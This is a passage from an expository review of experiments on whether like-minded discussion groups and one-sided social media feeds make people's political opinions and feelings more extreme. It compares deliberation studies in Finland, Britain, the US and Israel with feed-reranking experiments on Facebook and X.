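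This experiment is the best evidence that the way a discussion is run can stop a like-minded group from polarising, because groups were randomly assigned to have rules or not. But it tested the rules and the moderator together, and Lindell and colleagues say they were interested in the whole package, not the effect of each element. A printed sheet of rules might work just as well without a moderator, or it might do nothing.

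The package may also have done more than keep the conversation orderly. Lindell and colleagues say the moderator of a like-minded group should encourage members to examine their own arguments critically and to remember that people outside the group disagree and may have a point. This partly makes up for the absence of opponents. If this encouragement was what worked, courtesy and equal speaking time would not be enough to prevent polarisation.

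Swedish may also have been a favourable topic for the experiment. In the recruitment survey, 73% agreed that studying Swedish should be voluntary, but 60% also agreed that the language was an essential part of Finnish society. Two people with the same overall score could therefore disagree about particular policies, so even a like-minded group could have something to argue about. The same was probably true of immigration in Turku, where a person might welcome foreign workers but want fewer asylum seekers. A rule that people should give reasons can bring out these disagreements, but would probably have less effect in a group that agreed on everything.

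### Labour and Conservative supporters

Hobolt and colleagues gave facilitators as little to do as possible so that the discussions would be closer to ordinary political conversation. Between September and December 2021, they recruited 724 Labour and Conservative supporters in England through Facebook advertisements. After a five-minute video about the government's New Plan for Immigration, which would make life harder for asylum seekers who arrived illegally, most participants discussed the plan on Zoom for 30 minutes. Each of the 86 groups had six to eight members, either all from one party or evenly split. The researchers assigned people by the alphabetical order of their first names on the session's attendance list. This is not strictly random, but the order should be unrelated to how a discussion would affect them.

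The facilitator asked everyone in turn for a brief opinion on the plan, then let the group talk freely. Nobody told participants which parties the others supported, but large majorities in the like-minded groups agreed that members of their group voted the same way. Hearing everyone's opinion at the start also made it easy for participants to compare themselves with the rest of the group, as social comparison theory requires.

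Before the discussion, Conservatives rated the plan 7.8 out of 10 on average and Labour supporters 2.2. Afterwards, allowing for initial ratings, Conservatives from like-minded groups rated it higher than Conservatives from mixed groups, and Labour supporters from like-minded groups rated it lower than those from mixed groups. Together these effects made the gap between the parties well over one point larger among people from like-minded groups. If the two parties contributed equally, the effect for each was a little more than 5% of the scale.

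This is a difference between two kinds of group, so it does not establish how far the like-minded groups themselves moved.

Hobolt and colleagues measured hostility between party supporters by subtracting each person's warmth towards the other party from their warmth towards their own, on a scale from −100 to +100. After people discussed asylum policy, the average score rose by 1.97 points in like-minded groups and fell by 3.2 in mixed groups. Both changes were statistically significant, but the fall in mixed groups accounted for about three-fifths of the difference between the two kinds of group.

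The rise of 1.97 points in like-minded groups is only 1% of the scale, or 2% of its upper half, which is the only part people use in practice because hardly anyone rates the other party above their own. The effect is small, but participants spent only half an hour with strangers.

Hobolt and colleagues found a statistically significant effect on party feelings among Labour supporters but not among Conservatives. The two estimates were nearly the same size, so the difference in significance may be due to chance. On other questions, such as whether supporters of the other party were honest or selfish, the effects came almost entirely from Labour supporters. The researchers tentatively suggest that supporters of a party in opposition have a greater need to think well of their own side. Testing this would require repeating the experiment under a Labour government.

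The Turku experiment gives much the same result as the British one if we compare like-minded groups with mixed ones, as Hobolt and colleagues did for policy views. The two seem to conflict because like-minded opponents of immigration moderated in Turku. But those opponents moved 1.12 points less towards the other side than opponents in mixed groups did. Supporters moved slightly outwards in like-minded groups and hardly at all in mixed ones. Relative to its starting size, the gap between the camps therefore ended up wider among people from like-minded groups than among those from mixed ones, by at least 8% of the scale in Turku and something over 10% in Britain. The unlucky draw in Turku probably inflates its figure a little. The researchers reached opposite main conclusions partly because the Turku team compared like-minded groups with their own starting point, while Hobolt and colleagues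 compared them with mixed groups.

### One-sided groups that researchers did not assign

Three other studies compare like-minded and mixed groups but did not assign people to them at random. They are weaker evidence on the effect of group composition, but they cover more topics.

The largest of these experiments, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), involved 1,173 Americans in groups of three, 391 groups in all. Everyone first read a short neutral summary of a policy, then discussed it with their group by text for ten minutes. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people to work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

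The experiment mainly tested ways to prepare for a discussion. For seven minutes beforehand, a randomly assigned third of the participants reflected on the policy with a chatbot, another third answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an irrelevant video. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be neutral and to help people separate what they knew from what they assumed.

The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to a one-sided group. They wanted every group to contain at least one supporter and one opponent, but two of the policies had too few people on one side. As a result, 88 groups had no members on opposing sides. These made up 53% of the groups discussing public broadcasting and 17% of those discussing facial recognition, so roughly three-quarters of the one-sided groups must have been discussing public broadcasting.

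Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7, and Li and colleagues measured extremity as the distance from 4, which runs from 0 to 3. In one-sided groups, average extremity rose from 2.08 to 2.39 during the discussion. In mixed groups, it rose from 1.92 to 1.96, which was not statistically significant. After the researchers adjusted for topic, starting views and demographics, the increase was still 0.23 points larger in one-sided groups.

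Folding the scale in half makes the shift look larger compared with those in other studies. An increase of 0.31 is about 10% of the folded scale, which runs from 0 to 3, but about 5% of the original seven-point scale, in the same range as the shifts in experiments from around 1970. The average member of a one-sided group started only about one step from the end of the scale, which left little room for a larger increase.

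The reflection made no clear difference to the rise in extremity. Extremity rose by 0.24 points in one-sided groups whose members had used the chatbot, 0.35 in those who had reflected in writing and 0.36 in those who had watched the video. All three increases were significant, but the differences between them were not. The chatbot may have had a modest benefit, since its groups had the smallest increase, but an experiment with about 30 one-sided groups in each condition could easily have failed to detect it.

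This does not contradict the Finnish result on discussion rules. The chatbot improved the quality of discussion, judged by measures such as how well people justified their claims and how respectfully they treated counterarguments. But almost all of the improvement was in groups that contained both sides, perhaps because preparing for an opponent helps only when one is present. In one-sided groups, quality was about the same in all three conditions, so the experiment couldn't show whether better discussion would have prevented polarisation there.

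Moral questions produced a similar pattern. In *Interbrain Synchrony Mitigates Extremism Within Echo Chambers*, Sobeh, Vakrat and Shamay-Tsoory (2025) had 188 people in Israel judge ten dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by harming one. Participants rated the proposed action from 1 (completely inappropriate) to 8 (completely appropriate). Groups of four then had 140 seconds to agree on a rating, after which each person rated the action again in private.

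The researchers assigned people to groups at random and classified each discussion afterwards. A discussion counted as homogeneous if all four members had started on the same side of the scale, which was true of 98 of the 422 discussions (23%). If opinion had been evenly divided on every dilemma, chance would have produced only 12.5%, so some dilemmas must have had a popular answer. People might become more extreme on those dilemmas for reasons unrelated to the group, so the analysis gives each dilemma its own baseline.

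Members moved 0.186 points closer to an end of the scale after discussions in like-minded groups, and 0.19 points towards the middle after discussions in mixed groups. Each shift is about 2.7% of the scale. There was no control group, but regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the outward shift, because it would normally pull members of like-minded groups back towards the middle.

The extremity measures in both studies ignore which side a person is on. Someone who moves from mild approval to strong disapproval counts as more extreme, even though this would pull a group that leaned towards approval back towards the middle. Such reversals are probably rare in one-sided groups, but they mean that neither figure exactly measures group polarisation.

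Sobeh and colleagues also recorded what people said. In 28% of the homogeneous discussions, somebody gave arguments for the side that no member had taken. In 35% of the mixed discussions, people heard only one side, even though at least one member had privately disagreed. A group's mix of views therefore only imperfectly predicts which arguments its members hear. This may help explain the Turku results, where like-minded people talked under rules about justifying their opinions and staying open to other points of view.

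The researchers scanned members' brains during the discussions. Homogeneous groups became less extreme, relative to mixed ones, when activity in one part of the frontal lobes rose and fell together across members. The researchers found this in only one of the ten brain regions they tested. They caution that the synchrony may reflect a flexible way of thinking rather than cause it.

The remaining study, Khan and Siu's *How College Students Can Depolarize*, has the weakest comparison. It covers 541 current and former American students who took part in an online event in May 2021. The event had balanced briefings, an automated moderator and panels of experts, and participants did not have to reach agreement. The sample was overwhelmingly liberal. The average moved towards the middle of the scale on seven of 12 proposals, but the movement was statistically significant on only three: a regional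 minimum wage, a $15 minimum wage and electing the president by national popular vote. The group polarised on some voting reform proposals, which became more popular.

Khan and Siu also sorted the discussion groups afterwards into those with at least one conservative and those with none. In the groups without conservatives, views on economic proposals tended to stay the same or become more moderate, while views on some other questions became more extreme. People in these groups felt a little less hostile to the Republican Party after the discussion. These results show that discussion among liberals need not make them more extreme on every question. But the groups without conservatives could include people who placed themselves exactly in the centre, and the study reports no control group.

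Khan and Siu report that 91% of participants moderated on at least one of the 12 proposals. Even if nobody had changed their mind, 93% would do so if each person had a one-in-five chance of happening to mark a less extreme answer on each proposal.

### Rules, information, topic and task

The next table sets out the shifts for which the studies give comparable measurements. None of the figures subtracts changes in a control group.

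| Participants | Like-minded groups | Mixed groups | Time to talk | Rules and moderation | Origin of the like-minded groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turku, opponents of immigration | 4.8% inwards | 12.8% inwards | Over 3 hours | Rules and a moderator | Random assignment |
| Turku, supporters of immigration | Slightly outwards | No clear change | Over 3 hours | Rules and a moderator | Random assignment |
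| British partisans, feelings about parties | 1.0% outwards | 1.6% inwards | 30 minutes | Light facilitation | Random assignment |
| Americans discussing three policies | 5% outwards | 0.7% outwards | 10 minutes | None | Skewed recruitment |
| Israelis discussing moral dilemmas | 2.7% outwards | 2.7% inwards | 140 seconds | None | Chance |

In every row, like-minded groups moved further outwards, or less far inwards, than mixed groups. This is the most consistent finding in these experiments, and in the first three rows people were assigned to groups at random. Not all the like-minded groups moved outwards, however, as the Turku opponents moved inwards.

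Rules are the most popular explanation for that exception. Hobolt and colleagues suggest that deliberative settings reduce polarisation by encouraging balance and understanding, and the experiment on Swedish supports this, since it randomised the rules while keeping all the groups like-minded. But using its result to explain the difference between Turku and Britain takes some guesswork. The Turku discussions also lasted about six times as long as the British ones, began with a briefing on facts instead of a video of government ministers presenting their policy, and involved people chosen for their views on immigration rather than their party. The British participants could usually tell they were among their own side, which may have been less obvious in Turku. Any of these differences could matter, and no experiment here varied them separately.

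None of the studies randomised information either. The Turku researchers looked for its effect by comparing people who had learned a lot during the day with those who had not. How much opponents learned made no significant difference to how far they moved. Among supporters in like-minded groups, only those who had learned little became more extreme. This is only suggestive, because everyone heard the same briefing, and people who pay attention to a briefing may differ in other ways from those who don't. A proper test would give balanced material to half of the like-minded groups and none to the rest.

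The topic can move everyone in the same direction, whoever they are talking to. In the American experiment, participants moved against police facial recognition and Medicaid work requirements by about a third of a point each, or between 5% and 6% of the scale, which is as large as the outward shift in one-sided groups. This kind of shift will look like polarisation in groups that already leaned that way and like moderation in groups that leaned the other way. Researchers can recognise it only if they study both camps, as the Finnish and British teams did. Khan and Siu had almost no opponents of a $15 minimum wage in their study, so their students' declining support for it could mean that discussion moderates like-minded groups, or only that the arguments against the policy were persuasive. Democrats at America in One Room, who were in mixed groups, also became less supportive of the $15 minimum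 wage.

Only the groups discussing moral dilemmas had to agree on an answer. The British and American groups became more extreme without this requirement, as Myers and Bishop's students did in 1970. These experiments cannot show whether having to agree makes the shift larger, because the groups that had to agree also discussed a different subject and had barely two minutes to talk.

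## From discussion groups to online echo chambers

People often use the laboratory findings to explain how social media affect politics. They argue that like-minded groups become more extreme when they talk, and that social media make people more extreme by sorting them into such groups. Sunstein introduced the term "echo chamber" for such an environment, according to *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024). A "filter bubble" is a similar environment that a recommendation algorithm creates by showing people more of what they already like.

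This argument works only if what people see online is one-sided, reading it affects them in roughly the way a discussion does, and the effects add up over time. They must add up because a single shift of 5% of the scale would not turn anybody into an extremist.

"Extreme" can also mean two things here. People's opinions on policy may move further from the centre, or people may come to dislike the other side more. Political scientists call this growing dislike affective polarisation, and usually measure it with 100-point warmth ratings like those in the British experiment. Several of the experiments below changed only opinions or only dislike.

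### How one-sided people's feeds are

The best figures come from Facebook's own records, which Nyhan, Settle and colleagues analysed with its owner, Meta, in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). The study covered what American adults saw on the platform in the summer of 2020. A classifier estimated each user's politics, and the researchers inferred the politics of a page or group from its audience. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. The rest came from sources that did not lean clearly either way.

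Only 20.6% of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources, which is about as close as Facebook comes to the one-sided groups in laboratory experiments. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States, so that share still implies about 48 million people. But slightly more users, 23.1%, got less than a quarter of their content from like-minded sources.

These figures are based on who posted something, not on its topic, so a like-minded cousin's holiday photographs count as like-minded content. For the median user, political posts made up 6.9% of the feed and news 6.7%.

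Researchers disagree about whether echo chambers exist, largely because they measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 quantitative studies published up to the end of 2023. Researchers who mapped connections between users often found echo chambers, while those who examined what people see, especially through surveys about all their media, tended not to. Terren and Borge had earlier reviewed 55 studies and found the same split between those using records of online behaviour and those using people's own reports.

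Both kinds of result can be correct, because someone may share posts only from political allies yet hear the other side from television, colleagues and relatives. Exposure matters more than sharing for the echo chamber argument, since an opposing argument can moderate someone who would never pass it on. *Online Intergroup Polarization Across Political Fault Lines*, a 2021 review, concludes that people exchange information across political lines online more often than researchers first thought, partly because their contacts include relatives and co-workers.

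### Scrolling compared with talking

In a discussion group of four, each member speaks for about a quarter of the time, whereas people on social media mostly read. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, recorded what thousands of Americans did on Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) over six months. Participants saw 196 million items in their feeds and wrote 1.2 million posts and comments, or about one for every 160 items. Brauer and colleagues found that people became more extreme when they repeated their own views, but not reliably when they heard others' views more often. People who rarely post should therefore be largely free of the effect of repeating their own views.

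A feed can still supply new arguments and show people where others stand, so persuasion and social comparison could both operate. But little of what people see is political. Untreated participants in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment saw an average of 267 posts a day. If 6.9% of these were political, that is about 18 posts, of which perhaps ten came from like-minded sources. Most would have taken a few seconds to read, whereas the participants in Colorado spent 15 minutes discussing a single question.

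Seeing what like-minded people think does not always make a group more extreme. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019), Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola ran two online experiments with factual questions that tend to provoke partisan bias. Participants gave a numerical estimate, saw the average estimate of a few others from their own party, and answered again. Their answers became more accurate. The Living Library's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* adds that the two parties' beliefs also became more similar, although neither party saw the other's estimates.

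This could happen if more accurate people are also more confident and revise their answers less. Suppose the true unemployment rate is 5%. Four members of one party guess 6, 8, 10 and 12%, an average of 9%, and four members of the other guess 4, 3, 2 and 1%, an average of 2.5%. For simplicity, everyone sees the average for their whole party. The most accurate person in each party keeps their answer, and the others move halfway to the average. The party averages are now about 8.6% and 2.7%, so both are closer to the truth and the gap between them has shrunk from 6.5 points to 5.9.

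People discussing politics freely have less reason to move towards the truth than Becker's participants, who exchanged numbers rather than arguments and answered questions that had correct answers. George Washington University, where Porter worked, reports Becker's caution that participants were motivated to be accurate, and that a group that wanted to stir up controversy might behave differently. On a question such as whether to admit more refugees, no fact makes moderates more confident than extremists. If the extremists are harder to move, the same process of mutual influence pushes the group's average towards the extreme.

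The result is also about divergence between camps, because an estimate of unemployment has no neutral midpoint from which a group could polarise. It is good evidence that communication within a party need not drive the parties apart on matters of fact, but much weaker evidence about values.

Wanting to be accurate may not prevent polarisation, though. In Hahn and colleagues' simulations, every agent started undecided and was designed only to seek the truth. Yet societies whose members communicated were more likely to end up with firm believers on both sides than societies whose members received the same evidence but didn't communicate. The problem was worse in larger networks. The agents treated every message as independent evidence, like the doctors who counted one laboratory report five times. They also spoke only when they were more than 80% sure, so they never heard each other's doubts.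 Becker's participants, by contrast, saw averages that included moderate estimates as well as extreme ones. People who post about politics are probably more like the simulated agents than like Becker's participants in this respect.

### Changing whose posts people see

If like-minded feeds make people more extreme, making the feeds less one-sided should reverse or at least slow the change. Nyhan and colleagues tested this on 23,377 Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020, which included the presidential election. Facebook moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups further down the feeds of a randomly chosen half of the users.

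| Source of posts | Unchanged feeds | Altered feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |

Among posts from sources that leaned one way or the other, the share from like-minded sources therefore fell from 72% to 56%. This is like replacing a laboratory group that has a clear majority with one that is almost evenly split.

The researchers found no measurable effect on any of their eight main measures of attitudes, which included opinions on issues, ideological extremity and affective polarisation (dislike of the other side). Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight. If people's answers have a standard deviation of a quarter of the scale, 0.12 standard deviations is 3% of the scale. In that case,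 the experiment would have detected a shift as large as the typical one in the early attitude experiments, but it could have missed a shift of 1% of the scale.

People with altered feeds saw fewer like-minded posts, but partly made up for this by being more likely to click on, like or share the ones they did see.

Adding opposing views had a worse result in an earlier experiment. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. They did not tell participants in advance that the account would repeat 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Participants rated ten policy statements on a seven-point scale before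 and after the month.

Republicans who received the offer moved 0.12 points to the right, or 2% of the scale, compared with Republicans who did not. Democrats moved 0.02 points to the left, which was not statistically significant. Bail and colleagues also report an effect of 0.60 points, or 10% of the scale, for Republicans who could answer every question about the account's posts. The 2% figure is safer. Only 53 people met the standard for the larger estimate, which also assumes that the offer affected nobody else. That is doubtful, because many others followed the account and remembered some of its messages.

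This was a backfire effect rather than group polarisation, since the Republicans moved away from the views of people they disagreed with and had not discussed anything with allies. The effect may also not be robust, as *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* found few such effects. Bail and colleagues could not tell whether their participants had reacted to opposing views, to more politics of any kind or to hearing from political elites. A stream of messages from the other party's leading figures is also very different from a moderated discussion in a mixed group, like those in Turku.

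### Dislike is easier to change than opinions

Exposure to the other side's news outlets had better results than exposure to its politicians. Levy (2020) randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to conservative or liberal news outlets. Those who saw more news from the opposing side came to view the opposing party less negatively, by about one point out of 100, but Levy found no evidence that their political opinions changed.

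Other researchers have removed hostile content instead of like-minded content. In *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity*, Steve Rathje and colleagues paid people to unfollow strongly partisan influencers on Twitter in two experiments, with 494 and 1,133 participants. Feelings towards the other party improved by 23.5% compared with the control group, and the improvement lasted at least six months. The percentage is relative, so it probably sounds larger than it is. If the control group rated the other party 20 out of 100, the improvement would be 4.7 points.

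In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, they showed 1,256 participants either more or fewer of these posts. Feelings towards the other party shifted by more than two points out of 100, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans.

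Stray and colleagues then tested five ways of reordering feeds on 9,386 people, from September 2024 to February 2025. One promoted posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum. On average across the five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points, as participants became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. In the British experiment, half an hour of like-minded discussion had widened the gap by slightly more than this.

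An experiment on X had the opposite pattern, changing opinions but not affective polarisation (dislike of political opponents). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 users in 2023 to the platform's algorithmic feed or a simple feed of the latest posts from accounts they followed. Among people who had been using the simple feed, seven weeks of the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For instance, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and crime.

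The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts only from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents, and from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, whose feeds became slightly less one-sided. It therefore did not simply put these users in an echo chamber. The shift in opinion seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. General promotion of conservative content can explain that shift at least as well as exposure to like-minded people can, although the algorithm also showed both groups more posts from activists on their own side.

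| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Opinions | Dislike of the other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | One-third fewer like-minded posts | 3 months | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Bail and colleagues | Opposing politicians and commentators added | 1 month | Republicans 2% of scale to the right | Not a main outcome |
| Levy | Opposing news outlets added | 2 months | No evidence of change | About 1 point less |
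| Rathje and colleagues | Hyperpartisan influencers removed | At least 6 months of follow-up | Not a main outcome | Feelings 23.5% better than controls' |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More or fewer hostile posts | 10 days | Not a main outcome | About 2 points more or less |
| Stray and colleagues | Constructive posts or news promoted | 6 months | Not a main outcome | Gap 1.5 points smaller |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | No measurable change |

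The experiments that cut hostile posts reduced dislike, while the one that cut like-minded posts did not. This is probably because most like-minded posts are harmless. Nyhan and colleagues removed about 50 of them a day from the average feed, but this cut uncivil posts by only 1.24. What people see about the other party may therefore matter more than how many of their contacts share their politics. The comparison is rough because the experiments ran on different platforms in different years.

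### Could the experiments have missed the effect?

Duration alone doesn't explain why cutting like-minded posts had no effect in three months, although defenders of the echo chamber argument can object that these experiments were short compared with ten years on Facebook. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect within ten days, and Stray and colleagues found one of similar size after six months.

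A better objection is that the change in exposure was too small. People with altered Facebook feeds still saw about 92 like-minded posts a day, and Facebook was only one of their sources of information. The change removed a third of like-minded posts, so if effects are proportional to exposure, removing all of them would have three times the effect. In that case, an experiment that rules out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations from removing a third can't rule out an effect of 0.3 from removing them all, which would be about 8% of the scale on the assumption used earlier. But the estimates were mostly close to zero, and would still be small if tripled.

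Studies of social media use as a whole suggest a larger effect. Gauthier and colleagues note that a 2018 experiment reduced people's political polarisation by paying them to leave Facebook temporarily. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, by Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, found that most research, including causal studies in established democracies, linked heavier use to more polarisation. But leaving a platform removes outrage, advertising and news as well as like-minded company, so these results do not identify echo chambers as the cause.

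The strongest reply is that people had already become more extreme before the experiments began. If years of like-minded posts caused this, removing a third of those posts for three months would not necessarily reverse it. The best evidence comes from Gauthier and colleagues, who found that switching the algorithm on changed people's opinions, but switching it off for people who were used to it did not change theirs back. A plausible reason is their finding that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear after it was switched off. Experiments that only switch an algorithm off, as Meta's did in 2020, could miss such an effect.

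People had chosen their original feed themselves, and the 24% who preferred the simple one may have been easier to influence for other reasons. The researchers found that differences in age, education and similar characteristics did not explain the result, but they could not rule out differences in personality. The lasting change was a move to the right, which supports the idea that effects on opinion can persist, but not that each side drifts towards its own extreme.

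If effects build up over years, people who had been on Facebook longer might also respond differently to a change in their feed, but Nyhan and colleagues looked for this and found no sign of it. In *Users' polarisation in dynamic discussion networks*, Kopacheva and Yantseva (2022) analysed almost 1.2 million Swedish-language tweets about immigration from 2012 to 2019. They concentrated on users who remained active over time, who resemble a discussion group much more than the average reader does. The tone became more negative after the refugee crisis of 2015, but they found little evidence that users had polarised. However, they measured the emotional tone of tweets, which is an imperfect guide to opinion. They also looked for a widening spread or two separate clusters, so they could have missed a community whose members all became more extreme in the same direction.

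Echo chambers and extreme opinions may also appear together because they have the same cause. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of mathematical models, reaches this conclusion about many of the models it covers. If people tend to follow those they agree with and also adopt some of their opinions, clusters will form and harden at the same time. A survey will then find that people in one-sided networks hold stronger views. Hiding some like-minded posts would not change either tendency.

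These experiments also cannot show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed at once, because each participant's friends kept their old feeds and went on posting as before. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, because it would give politicians and journalists a reason to write less hostile posts. Their study could alter feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones.

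Nyhan and colleagues suggest experiments on new users, which would be the most direct way to test whether the effects had already built up. Researchers could randomly give people joining a platform either a one-sided or a mixed feed and follow them for a year or more. This raises an ethical problem because a one-sided feed might make some people more extreme. To avoid that risk, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, though they acknowledge that an increase might have had a larger effect.
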